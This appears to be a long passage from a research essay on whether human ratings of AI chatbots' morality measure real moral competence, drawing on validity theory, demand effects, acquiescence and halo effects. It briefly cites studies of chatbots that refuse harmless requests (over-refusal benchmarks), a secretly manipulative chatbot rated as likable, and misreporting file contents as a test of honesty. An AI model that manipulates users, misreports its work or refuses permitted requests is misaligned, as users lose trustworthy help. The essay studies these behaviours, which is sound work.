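With ten items, an alpha of 0.824 corresponds to an average correlation between items of about 0.32. A scale can therefore have a respectable alpha even if its items aren't very similar, or don't all reflect a single underlying quality. For example, ten items in two unrelated groups of five would also have an alpha of about 0.82 if the items within each group correlated at 0.72.

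If the ten items do have one thing in common, it could be a real quality of the writing. GPT-4's explanations may have been better thought out, which would make them seem more rational and their author more trustworthy. It could also be a halo effect, in which participants formed one favourable impression and let it influence all ten answers. In either case, people who prefer GPT-4 on one item would tend to prefer it on the others, so we should expect a high alpha. All ten items used the same participants, passages and answer format, so the correlations between them are, in Campbell and Fiske's terms, between different traits measured by one method, like those between the children's ratings of honesty and courtesy.

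The item averages are some evidence against a pure halo effect. GPT-4 had a clear lead on intelligence but none on compassion, so participants were not simply picking the same passage on all ten items. Alpha does not reflect this because it ignores differences between the items' averages.

A more basic limitation is that alpha describes differences between participants, who all judged the same passages by the same AI. The result shows that people who leaned toward GPT-4 on virtue also tended to lean toward it on intelligence. It can't show that a more virtuous AI would score higher on virtue, because participants judged only one AI. Cronbach and Meehl described a similar problem with tests of empathy in which a judge predicted how another person would answer a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on how the judge tended to see people in general, so they weren't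 evidence of insight into any particular person.

The choice of traits to average also matters. Aharoni and colleagues scored "emotional" in reverse, so an author who seemed more emotional received a lower score. That may be sensible for a scale of quality, but philosophers who regard sympathy as central to morality would object to it in a scale of moral competence. "Intelligent" and "rational" raised the score, even though a clever and rational person can behave terribly.

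In 1955, four years after Cronbach published his paper on alpha, he and Meehl called it unwise for test manuals to list uninterpreted internal-consistency figures under "validity", and warned that high internal consistency can lower validity. For example, replacing "compassionate" with three rewordings of "trustworthy" could raise a morality scale's alpha because the items would agree more closely, but the scale would cover less of morality.

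To find out whether the score reflects competence or a general impression, researchers would need many AI systems and a second way to measure the same trait. For example, they could compare each system's rated honesty with how often it misreports the contents of a file. If the ratings are valid, rated honesty should track this behavior more closely than it tracks rated intelligence.

### Does the attribute have to cause the score?

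Validity theorists disagree about what this evidence should establish. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, held that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted and used, not of the test itself. He wanted a single judgement of how well evidence and theory support both the interpretation and the use. He applied this view to ratings as well as tests, and to attributes of objects as well as people, so it covers moral ratings of a chatbot.

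Messick named two main threats to validity. The first, which he called construct underrepresentation, is that an assessment may leave out important parts of the construct. For instance, ten passages about incidents such as an armed robbery and a T-shirt at a funeral leave out most of what a moral adviser has to deal with. The second is that scores may vary for reasons unrelated to the construct, and these can make a task too easy or too hard. A musician seems better at sight-reading if she has already practised the piece. Similarly, a language model may do well on a moral dilemma because its training text contained many discussions of it.

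He also included the consequences of using the scores. If a company used impression scores to promote a chatbot as a moral counsellor, the evidence would have to cover what happened to the people the chatbot counselled. Harm to them would count against the scores' validity if it arose because the scores had measured the wrong thing.

Kane made the procedure more explicit in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*. He proposed that researchers set out the interpretive argument, meaning the inferences that lead from a score to a conclusion, and then evaluate it. When a score records impressions, each inference from seeming moral to being morally competent needs its own support.

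Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought this approach made validity too complicated. For them, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They wanted researchers to study how the attribute produces the score instead of studying correlations with other attributes. By this definition, a moral impression score is valid only if moral competence exists in AI systems and systems with more of it get higher scores *because* they have more.

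The two views can lead to different conclusions. Impression scores might correlate well with good conduct among this year's chatbots only because the richest companies spend the most on both pleasant prose and safety. Messick and Kane could then let a buyer use the scores to choose among those chatbots, provided the buyer claimed no more than that. Borsboom and colleagues would say the scores do not measure moral competence, because it plays no part in producing them. The correlation would also fail once someone gave a badly behaved chatbot a pleasant style.

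Existing experiments provide some evidence about that causal process. In the study by Meincke and colleagues, the labels influenced people's choices, so those choices didn't depend on the advice alone. In another study, participants rated a secretly manipulative chatbot about as likable as a neutral one, so that rating didn't reflect a morally important difference between the two systems. Neither result rules out some influence of moral competence on impression scores.

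### Construct validity in AI evaluation

Researchers have recently begun to apply these ideas to AI, mostly to benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences to see how well language model benchmarks measured what their names implied, and produced a checklist for designing new ones.

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares the three theories of validity and prefers Cronbach and Meehl's. He argues that Borsboom's account is too demanding, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess morality as an internal attribute rather than behave in ways that resemble it. Research on models' internal mechanisms has mostly explained narrow things, such as how models represent a landmark or do addition.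 Messick and Kane avoid that difficulty, but he thinks they offer little help in working out what a construct like morality is.

He therefore wants researchers to write down the network before building the tests. Researchers usually begin with a benchmark for a complex capability, and he gives Delphi as an example. His worked example is reasoning, for which psychologists have a well-supported theory of how it relates to memory and other abilities. Moral psychology has no comparably supported theory, so his advice would be much harder to follow for moral competence.

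A network taken from human psychology may also fail to fit a machine. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare giving a human personality test to a language model with attaching a heart monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot had died. They write the score on a test item as

X = a + λξ + ε,

where ξ is the trait, λ is how strongly the item responds to it, *a* is the item's baseline and ε is noise. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the same general kind of model, in which unobserved capabilities account for the correlations between benchmarks. To compare people with machines, researchers first have to show that the item works in the same way for both, a property known as measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues in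 which instruments for sexism, racism and morality failed to carry over to language models.

Sühr and colleagues discuss tests that models take, but their argument extends to ratings that people give them. A person who explains clearly why a robbery was wrong has probably given some thought to right and wrong, whereas a language model can write an equally clear explanation for almost any conclusion. An item such as "gave a thoughtful explanation" might therefore have a fairly high λ for people and a low one for chatbots, in which case a scale that worked well for human advisers would mislead us about chatbots.

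Asking the model about itself is not an easy substitute. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' answers to a questionnaire written for language models with their scores on a standard human personality inventory and with ratings of 2,500 responses to prompts designed to elicit behaviour. The comparison with behaviour is the stricter test, because the two questionnaires share much of their method. As the title indicates, the models' reports about themselves did not match how they behaved.

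Agreement between raters can also be misleading. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) discusses tests in which judges score an AI agent's conversation with a simulated customer. If the simulated customer doesn't behave like a real one, the judges may agree perfectly, but Caban argues that they are agreeing about a distorted signal. Many studies don't even establish that raters agree. Of the 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no measure of agreement between raters that corrected for chance.

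*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the largest application of Campbell and Fiske's reasoning to AI so far. The study ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight with technical problems, and compared how the rest ranked the models. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with benchmarks of general capability than with each other. Some of them may therefore be measuring how capable a model is rather than the qualities they are named for.

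One case is BBQ, a widely used test of bias. In a typical question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A sexist model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. Models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model.

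Method variance was also large. Two benchmarks tended to rank models similarly if they shared a concept, but a shared scoring format predicted similarity about twice as strongly. The format effect was strongest for benchmarks in which a language model marks the answers. When Desai and colleagues separated those from all the others, a shared concept no longer predicted greater similarity. A language model that marks free-form answers does much the same job as a human rater, and it seems to bring its own habits to every benchmark it marks, as the schoolchildren did to every trait.

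So replacing ratings with an "ethics benchmark" does not by itself solve the problem. However, the findings do not prove that these benchmarks are invalid. Good moral judgement may require reasoning, which would explain some correlation with capability. Desai and colleagues also caution that concepts such as bias may have several parts that need not occur together, so two valid benchmarks could disagree.

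Some measures did well. Developers created over-refusal benchmarks to identify models that turn down harmless requests, which refusal benchmarks cannot detect. The two kinds of benchmark ranked models in nearly opposite orders, as expected if a model that is cautious about harmful requests also tends to refuse harmless ones. OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, was much more closely related to other over-refusal benchmarks than to any of the capabilities that Desai and colleagues tested as alternatives.

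## Can a study tell its participants what to answer?

Method variance can also come from participants' ideas about what a study is for. Orne (1962) argued in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* that participants try to work out what the researcher hopes to find, and that most would like to help. Psychologists had tended to treat participants as passive responders.

He began by testing how much people will do for an experimenter. When his team asked acquaintances for a favour and then requested five push-ups, they usually replied "Why?", whereas people who had agreed to take part in a short experiment replied "Where?" In another trial, an experimenter gave each participant about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions per sheet, took away the participant's watch and left. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up before the participants did. The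 team then tried to make the task more frustrating by adding cards that told participants to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start another. People still carried on for hours, and afterwards said it must have been an endurance test or something similar.

Orne described this work as highly informal, with three or four people in each group. And someone who obediently adds numbers all afternoon may still fill in a questionnaire honestly. But Orne also noticed that participants cared whether the experiment succeeded, and often asked afterward, "Did I ruin the experiment?" Someone with that worry has a reason to give the answer that seems right. Orne used the term demand characteristics for all the cues that reveal a researcher's hypothesis, including campus gossip, the recruitment notice, the laboratory, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. If researchers give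 the same test before and after a treatment, for example, anyone can tell that they expect a change.

Orne also tested what such cues can do by themselves. Other researchers had reported that people behave strangely after hours of sensory deprivation. Orne and a colleague had participants sign release forms and showed them a red panic button. The participants then spent four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. Ten control participants spent four hours in the same room without the button, knowing that they were controls. The panic-button group looked more "deprived" on 13 of 14 measures, as Orne had predicted. Six of the differences were significant at a lenient 10% level, when chance alone would produce one or two.

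Cues can also lower a score. Orne suspected that subtle cues are the most likely to produce the answer the researcher wants, because people who see exactly what that is may overcorrect in trying to be honest.

### Demand and expectancy

Suppose a researcher introduces a chatbot as caring, and a participant then rates its warmth six out of seven. The participant may have felt no warmth but guessed that the researcher wanted a high score, which is a demand effect. Or the introduction may have made the conversation feel warmer, as a sugar pill can relieve pain in someone who thinks it is medicine. This is an expectancy effect, and the participant is reporting the experience honestly. The two effects can overlap. Orne thought people respond to demand largely without being aware of it, and wanting to have the right experience may help produce it.

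If believing that a chatbot cares comforts lonely people, that comfort is a real benefit. But neither kind of score is good evidence that this chatbot is more caring than another, because the same introduction would have raised the other's score too. Anonymous forms and a neutral interviewer reduce the wish to please, but they don't remove a sincere expectation. To measure the effect of that expectation, researchers have to introduce the same system in different ways.

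### How a study could raise its own scores

A study of an ethical AI can reveal what the researchers hope to find before participants see the AI, for instance through a recruitment notice with a title like "Can a robot be a moral adviser?" The instructions can reveal it too. Momen and colleagues asked participants to judge Delphi's moral competence and trustworthiness, so participants knew before typing a question which qualities interested the researchers, and that the researchers thought a machine might have them. Someone who came across a question-answering program on their own might never have thought to call it morally competent.

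This instruction created an opportunity for bias, but it doesn't show how large the bias was, or even its direction. Participants weren't told which answer to give, and people told to test a machine may look harder for faults. People who only wanted to please would also probably not have complained about the lack of justifications or been so reluctant to rely on such a system, though praising a system is easier than promising to use it.

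An interviewer's presence can strongly affect participants' answers. In *"Yours is Better!"*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) interviewed 450 male rickshaw drivers and university students in Bangalore. In the first experiment, an interviewer played the same video clip on two identical phones, mentioned that one of them used her new video player, and asked for an honest opinion. Of 200 men, 103 preferred the clip on her phone, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference. Rickshaw drivers favored her phone 35 to 7 when a foreign interviewer spoke to them through a translator. Students favored it 24 to 14 when the interviewer was local, a gap that could be due to chance.

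Dell and colleagues then made one of the clips visibly worse. Four of 50 drivers preferred the bad clip when the interviewer claimed neither player as hers, but 27 of 50 did when the foreign interviewer said the player showing it was hers. Students were harder to sway, but the number who preferred the bad clip still rose from one to ten out of 50.

A person who rates a robot in front of its builders is in a similar position to those drivers, although the difference in status is usually smaller. In the Delphi study, the researchers were assessing another organisation's system, so any participants who knew this had less reason to spare the researchers' feelings.

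The interviewer in Bangalore had also called her player "new", so part of the preference may have been for novelty. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock tested this separately in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes* (2026). They had 48 people compare pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The versions in each pair worked identically and differed only in cosmetic details and an "old" or "new" label. Up to 77% of participants preferred the "new" version, depending on the product. Ratings differed much less. The "new" label raised the search engine's ratings by at most 7.1%, while the chatbots' ratings depended on which one the participant preferred, with the favourite scoring up to 11.6% higher.

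Delphi also got high scores as a web page, so the novelty of a robot body can't be the main reason for its high scores, even though a humanoid robot is much more of a novelty than a relabelled search engine.

### How large are demand effects?

*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies in which researchers deliberately gave participants cues about the hypothesis. On average, the cues moved responses toward the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31). On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, that shift is about a quarter of a point.

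But the effect varied so much that the next study of this kind might find a shift anywhere from 0.89 standard deviations toward the hypothesis to 0.46 away from it. On the same seven-point scale, that is from about 1.1 points higher to 0.6 points lower. So we can't correct a published score by subtracting a quarter of a point. Still, demand is unlikely to be the whole reason people in the charity lottery study rated GPT-5.5 nearly one standard deviation above human advisers, since that gap is at the edge of the range.

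Answers to online surveys seem fairly resistant to hints about what researchers expect. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 respondents. Some respondents learned nothing about the purpose, some got a hint, and some read the full hypothesis. In one survey, different groups read opposite hypotheses. Knowing the hypothesis did not make the results fit it any better. The researchers then offered some people a $0.25 bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. This made no detectable difference in the samples from a commercial survey company, but on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, it increased the effect in one experiment by 14 percentage points. Evidently, some people could produce the desired result but didn't do so without payment.

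This was partly because many respondents weren't paying attention. A sizeable share could not pick the hypothesis from a list minutes after reading it. Someone questioning a robot in a laboratory is more likely to remember what the researchers said. Mummolo and Peterson also limited their conclusions to surveys that people fill in by themselves, with no researcher there to hint at the hypothesis.

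There is a further reason why their result says little about a study like the one on Delphi. Suppose demand adds *d* points to every rating, whatever people are rating. If AI advice would otherwise score *q*_A and human advice *q*_H, a comparison of the two gives

(*q*_A + *d*) − (*q*_H + *d*) = *q*_A − *q*_H,

and the demand effect cancels out. Mummolo and Peterson measured whether knowing the hypothesis changed differences like this one, so they would have missed a shift that was the same in both groups. A study of a single AI reports *q*_A + *d* and can't separate the two parts.

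*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) describes a method economists use to put limits on *d*. Researchers deliberately push some participants towards higher answers and others towards lower ones. The World Bank's *more experimenter demand effects* quotes the wording. In the weak version, participants read that the researchers expect people with these instructions to invest more (or less) than they normally would, and in the strong version, that they will be doing the researchers a favour if they give more (or less). If ordinary demand is no stronger than these pushes, the unbiased answer lies between the averages of the two groups.

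For example, suppose an AI scores 5.7 from people pressured to rate high and 5.3 from people pressured to rate low, while a human adviser scores 5.2 and 4.9. The AI's unbiased lead is then between 0.1 points (5.3 − 5.2) and 0.8 points (5.7 − 4.9), so it is ahead, but perhaps only trivially.

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth found bounds on demand effects that averaged 0.13 standard deviations across 11 standard tasks, and concluded that typical effects are probably modest. Many of the tasks were games in which players share or risk money, so participants could lose money by pleasing the researcher. Users lose no money by rating a chatbot generously. Mummolo and Peterson note this difference between money games and attitude questions, but found no demand effects in their own attitude questions.

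Other recent work is also mostly reassuring. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports no sign of these effects among 2,254 participants. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with them. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* tested a worst case in which a dishonest researcher pushes one group's answers up and the other's down. This never eliminated or reversed a real difference, in the laboratory or online, but it sometimes created a false difference in the larger online samples. In a big online study, a slight lead for an AI is therefore easier to explain by demand than a large lead.

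Automating a study doesn't guarantee that participants won't be influenced by what they think the researchers want. In *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024), people who believed they were testing a research-based keyboard gave it better ratings and also typed better. Politeness alone doesn't improve typing, so they must have tried harder, or confidence must have helped them.

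### Telling people that an AI is caring

Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and Maes published the most relevant experiment in 2023. According to Zewe, in *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 310 participants talked to a chatbot for about 30 minutes to decide whether they would recommend it to a friend for mental health support. Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot* reports that the researchers first told one group that the chatbot was an ordinary text-completion program with no motives, another that its training had given it empathy, and a third that it was manipulative and would act nice to sell a service. Half of each group talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and the other half to a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s.

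Afterwards, 88% of the participants who had heard that the chatbot was caring believed what they had heard, compared with 79% of those who had heard it was neutral and 44% of those who had heard it was manipulative. The "caring" group also rated the chatbot's mental health advice higher. The introductions affected people's views of the GPT-3 chatbot more than their views of ELIZA.

Some of the 88% may have been repeating what the researchers had told them, and others may sincerely have found the chatbot caring. Some may also have been rating a conversation that really was better, because people who thought the chatbot was caring wrote to it more warmly and its replies became warmer in turn. That would fit the weaker effect with ELIZA, whose fixed rules give it less scope to respond to a user's tone. Showing every group the same finished transcript would remove this last possibility. In any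 case, a sentence or two from the researchers changed the ratings of an identical system.

Most of the third group rejected the warning, so people didn't accept every description. But this is not very reassuring, because people believed the favourable one, and developers are far more likely to introduce their own product as caring than as manipulative.

No direct replication seems to have appeared. The closest later test, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), used a computer mouse that supposedly had AI support. People expected to perform better with it, but neither their performance nor their later assessment of the mouse improved. The researchers suggest this may be because people know mice so well. Users can also tell at once whether a pointer hit its target. It is much harder to tell whether a chatbot's moral advice was good, so expectations may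 have more influence on how people judge it.

### Which designs are most exposed?

Orne thought that every experiment has demand characteristics, so researchers should find out what they are. His simplest method was to ask participants afterwards what they thought the study was about, starting with a broad question and not accepting "I don't know". He warned that the answers could mislead, because a participant who admits to guessing the purpose may spoil the data, and neither side wants that. Because of this "pact of ignorance", as he called it, more than seven of the participants in the study by Aharoni and colleagues may have suspected that an AI had written some of the passages. Participants may also infer a study's purpose from their own answers, so someone who gave high scores may conclude that the researchers wanted high scores.

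Orne's other main method avoids that last problem. Researchers show a separate group the study's instructions and materials and ask them to answer as if they had taken part. For a chatbot study, this group would see the recruitment notice, the instructions and the questionnaire, but none of the chatbot's replies. If their scores matched those of the real participants, the replies might have had little to do with the result. Orne regarded such a match as grounds for suspicion, not as proof. The group might simply have guessed correctly how good chatbots are.

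The keyboard researchers ran a similar study of a virtual reality illusion in which people feel that a virtual body is their own. Participants in a thought experiment gave the responses the hypothesis predicted even when they had not experienced the illusion.

Participants are most likely to give the answer they think researchers want when the researchers present their own system in person, say they are studying its morality, and ask for a score with no other system for comparison. The Delphi study had some of these features, since participants knew what they were assessing and the robot and the web page both gave the same system's answers. The lottery study of GPT-5.5 included human advisers for comparison, but participants knew whether their adviser was a human or an AI, so anyone who wanted to help the AI win could have done so.

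Blind online comparisons, such as those by Aharoni and colleagues and by Meincke and colleagues, are the least vulnerable to participants' desire to please, because people can't favour the AI if they don't know which answer it wrote. Where blinding is impossible, as with a robot, researchers can have someone with no stake in the system run the sessions, and can present a second system in exactly the same way.

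Researchers can also ask fewer questions about opinions. Dell and colleagues cite a study in Indonesia in which government health workers found it hard to get patients to criticise their care. The study suggested asking about events instead. If a chatbot advised a man about keeping his sister's inheritance, researchers could ask him whether it mentioned her claim to the money before asking whether it was fair.

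## Can the questionnaire produce the high score?

The wording of a questionnaire can lead participants to give an AI a higher score than they think it deserves, even if they don't know what the researchers hope to find. Some people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, a habit known as acquiescence bias. If every statement is favourable to the AI, such as "This chatbot knows right from wrong", this habit raises its score.

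Lee Cronbach studied this habit, called acquiescence, in true–false exams in 1942. Messick explains in *Response Sets* that it operates mainly when people are unsure of the answer. A weak student who guesses "true" gains marks on the true statements and loses them on the false ones, so the false statements better separate strong students from weak ones. In papers from 1946 and 1950, Cronbach treated acquiescence as one of many response sets, which are habits that make people answer differently when the same content is presented in a different form. Another is a preference for the middle of the scale.

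Someone who has asked a chatbot a few questions may have no settled view on whether it has a sense of right and wrong. Like a student who doesn't know the answer to a true-or-false question, they may guess "true" when they read a favourable statement about the chatbot.

### How strong is the habit?

*Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* (Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein, 2026) reanalysed and repeated a 2020 survey experiment by Hill and Roberts. Each respondent read either a political claim, such as that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, or its denial. Without acquiescence, the share who accept the claim should be about the same as the share who reject the denial. In the original survey, the first share was 14.7 percentage points higher. In the 2025 repeat, the gap was 11.7 points on the same survey platform and 4.9 on a better one.

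The gap combines two errors, since the habit makes people accept too many claims and reject too few denials. If the two errors are equal, one-sided wording adds about 7 points to agreement in the original survey and 2.5 on the better platform. These figures are only a rough guide, because people may be more or less sure about a chatbot's morals than about old election rumours.

Researchers have long found that less educated people acquiesce more. Hill and Roberts found this too, but Cruz and colleagues traced their result to 14 respondents whose education was recorded as −3105. Without them, people with postgraduate degrees appeared to acquiesce most. This pattern appeared again on the original platform but not on the better one, where the researchers could check people's education against the company's records. They attributed it to careless and dishonest respondents. A weaker version of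 the pattern remained even among people who passed every attention check, so these checks don't fully protect AI studies that use cheap panels.

Acquiescence also varies by country. In *Acquiescence response styles*, Rammstedt, Danner and Bosnjak analysed answers from almost 40,000 people in 20 European countries. They attributed 15% of the variation in acquiescence to national differences in corruption and collectivism, while education and conservatism explained some of the differences between people in the same country. *Mixed-worded scales and acquiescence in educational large-scale assessments* also reports variation between and within countries, across 16 questionnaires. A chatbot could therefore seem more moral in one country than in another just because people there agree more readily.

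### A neutral person who scores 4.8

Suppose someone has no opinion of a chatbot's morals, so that their honest answer to every item on a seven-point scale is 4.0, but they drift 0.8 points towards agreement. On items like "The chatbot is moral" they average 4.8 and look mildly favourable. On items like "The chatbot ignores right and wrong" they also average 4.8. Agreement is now unfavourable, so the researcher reverses the score by subtracting it from 8:

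8 − 4.8 = 3.2.

A balanced scale, with equal numbers of both kinds of item, gives (4.8 + 3.2) / 2 = 4.0, which is correct. The correction is slightly off near the ends of the response range. Someone whose honest score is 6.5 cannot score 7.3 because the maximum is 7, so they score 7 on the favourable items, 5.7 on the reversed ones and 6.35 overall.

A drift of 0.8 is also larger than the average drift in the political surveys. On a scale from 1 to 7, which spans six points, the surveys' figures of 7 and 2.5 percentage points would be about 0.4 and 0.15. This conversion is crude because judging a claim true or false is a different task from marking a scale. But it suggests that acquiescence can make a neutral average look slightly favourable and is unlikely to make a very unfavourable one look very favourable.

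### How balanced are the scales used for AI?

The trust questionnaire that researchers use most often for AI is the Trust between People and Automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, describe its 12 items, of which seven are favourable and five unfavourable. If researchers reverse the five and average all 12, our neutral person scores

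(7 × 4.8 + 5 × 3.2) / 12 ≈ 4.13,

so most of the drift disappears. But some researchers average the seven favourable items separately as a "trust" score, and that score goes back up to 4.8.

The Perceived Moral Agency scale has a similar weakness. According to the HRI Scale Database, its reversed items belong to the part about dependency on programming. When researchers score the two parts separately, those items can't offset a tendency to agree with the morality items.

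*Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* adapted items from that scale but reworded the dependency items as positive statements about the chatbot's autonomy. The 758 respondents, mostly students, rated their agreement from 1 to 5. Those who saw chatbots as more autonomous also saw them as more moral, with a standardised coefficient of 0.28. Some of that link may come from people who agree with everything. This tendency, called acquiescence, exaggerates relationships between positively worded scales, as *Factorial structure of Individual Work Performance Questionnaire (Version 1.0) revisited* points out. The researchers checked for bias from using a single method and found little sign of it. However, one of their checks detects bias only if a single factor explains at least half of the variation in all the answers, and acquiescence could distort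 a coefficient of 0.28 while explaining much less than that.

*Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) ran 160 tests on agree–disagree measures of attitudes such as populism and sexism, and found that acquiescence could distort results enough to turn a positive relationship into a negative one, or the reverse.

### What reversed items cost

Reversed items are harder to answer. *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items* gives the example of a tired person, who can easily agree with "I am tired" but finds it slightly harder to deny "I am fit". *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, a set of guidelines for writing questionnaires, advises using reversed items sparingly and warns that reversing an item by just adding "not" is especially confusing. A participant who thinks a chatbot is honest has to stop and think before answering "The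 chatbot is not dishonest".

These mistakes can also create an artificial second factor. A factor is an underlying attribute that a statistical analysis infers from correlations between answers. *More than just noise* describes simulations in which 10% of respondents answered the reversed items carelessly. That was enough for the usual analysis to reject the correct conclusion that a questionnaire measured one thing.

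Acquiescence, a general tendency to agree, can have the same effect. In *Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)*, Petrowski, Duhm and colleagues (2026) gave 2,522 Germans four items about how far they control their own lives, two worded in each direction. A one-factor model scored 0.83 on a fit index where 0.95 is acceptable. A two-factor model and a one-factor model that included acquiescence both scored 0.995. The team preferred the model with acquiescence because it was simpler.

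The same ambiguity affects a dispute over whether trust and distrust in AI are separate attitudes. Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and fill in the 12-item trust scale. Two factors, trust and distrust, fitted the answers better than one. The team argues that these are separate attitudes, so a person can have a lot of both, and cites brain imaging that links them to different regions. They may be right, but favourable and unfavourable items would also tend to separate if some participants agreed with both kinds, so the split by itself is weak evidence for two attitudes.

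Researchers can avoid much of this by naming both sides in the question. They can ask whether the chatbot was honest or misled the user, instead of asking for agreement with "The chatbot was honest". Cruz and colleagues prefer this format in most cases. If agree–disagree items are unavoidable, they suggest giving each participant the favourable or the unfavourable version at random. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* (Saris and Krosnick, 2005) examines response options that name the quality itself, such as "not at all honest" to "completely honest". This removes the statement that people might agree with, but *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015) notes that there was little evidence that such rewording improves the data.

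When participants choose between two answers, acquiescence can't favour either one because there is no statement to agree with. Some people may habitually pick whichever answer comes first, but researchers can deal with that by randomising the order. Participants must still choose one answer even if both are bad, and the options may leave out what they would really want, a complaint critics have also made about the Moral Machine, an online experiment on self-driving cars. Participants can also pick the better-written answer when asked which is more honest.

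### The halo effect

This last problem is an example of the halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike named in 1920. He had noticed that when superiors rated army officers on physique, intelligence, leadership and character, the ratings correlated more highly and more evenly than he thought the real qualities could. He concluded that raters formed a general view of a man as good or poor and let it influence their judgement of each quality.

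In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett tested whether people infer an AI's morals from its intelligence. They ran nine studies with 3,895 participants. In one, people read that experts had found either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom to be extremely high or very low in intelligence. They then answered "How moral do you think OmegaAI is?", or the same question about Tom, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). People expected both OmegaAI and Tom to be more moral when described as highly intelligent, and the difference in described intelligence accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings. Acquiescence can't explain this difference, because the question didn't ask anyone to agree with a statement and was the same for the high- and low-intelligence groups.

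In another study, participants rated an agent (an AI or a man) described as having very low intelligence, then rated it again after reading that a breakthrough had made it superhumanly intelligent. The AI's morality rating rose by about 1.1 points and the man's by about 0.2. Rating the same agent twice may have produced demand effects, so the study that gave each person only one description is better evidence.

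Participants may only have meant that a clever AI would know more about morality, which is a sensible guess. Myers and Everett therefore told later participants to treat intelligence purely as the ability to achieve goals, whatever the goals were. They also asked separately about moral competence, such as understanding norms, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help people and avoid harm. After the breakthrough, expected competence rose by about 2.5 points for the AI. Expected motivation also rose, by about 1.75 points for the AI and 0.84 for the man, although nothing in the description gave participants a reason to think that OmegaAI had become kinder.

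Myers and Everett argue that a halo alone can't explain their results, partly because intelligence raised expected competence more than expected motivation, whereas a pure halo should raise unrelated qualities about equally. That seems right, but a halo could still account for some of the rise in expected motivation. Participants also had little other information. Someone who has watched an AI lie would probably give less weight to its intelligence.

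Inferring morality from intelligence may be roughly accurate for the chatbots people use today. Myers and Everett note that more capable models tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, and attribute this largely to developers' safety work. The danger is a capable model whose developer skipped that work. People would probably still expect it to be moral, though the reason for the correlation would be gone.

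Being liked may likewise make a chatbot seem more moral. In the survey of 758 people, chatbots' perceived likeability and intelligence each predicted perceived morality, though the effects were small (coefficients of 0.21 and 0.20). The respondents only imagined asking a chatbot for advice. The survey also didn't vary how likeable the chatbot was, so people may have liked chatbots because they already thought them moral.

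### Does a warm tone make an AI seem moral?

Zhang and Zhao did vary the tone. PsyPost reports that their 447 participants first spent about six minutes chatting with a bot about stress. One version was supportive and used emojis, and the other was formal and efficient. The bot then gave a scripted recommendation about a moral dilemma, which either accepted harm to one person to save more people or refused to cause harm.

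Tone alone had no strong effect. People did not see the warm bot as much more capable of moral emotion, or the formal one as much more capable of moral choice. Its effect depended on the stakes and on what the bot recommended. When nobody's life was at risk, people tended to find the warm bot more trustworthy and more capable of moral feeling. In life-or-death cases, they credited the formal bot with more moral agency and feeling, particularly when it accepted harm to one person to save others. The study had eight combinations of tone, stakes and recommendation, with about 56 people in each if the groups were equal, so the finer patterns need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

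This counts against the idea that a developer can make any chatbot seem moral by making it friendlier. It fits the blind comparisons, which gave mixed evidence on polish. Even so, style affected impressions in Zhang and Zhao's study, where the same recommendation could seem more or less trustworthy depending on the tone and the stakes.

### Who answers, and what they will admit

Some people choose the answer that makes them look good, a habit called social desirability bias. It is a serious problem in personality tests, where people describe themselves. Someone rating a chatbot has less to hide, but may give it a lower rating to avoid admitting that they take moral advice from a machine. Among people who admire new technology, the bias might raise ratings instead. *Response Sets* describes a partial remedy, which is to offer a choice between statements that sound equally respectable.

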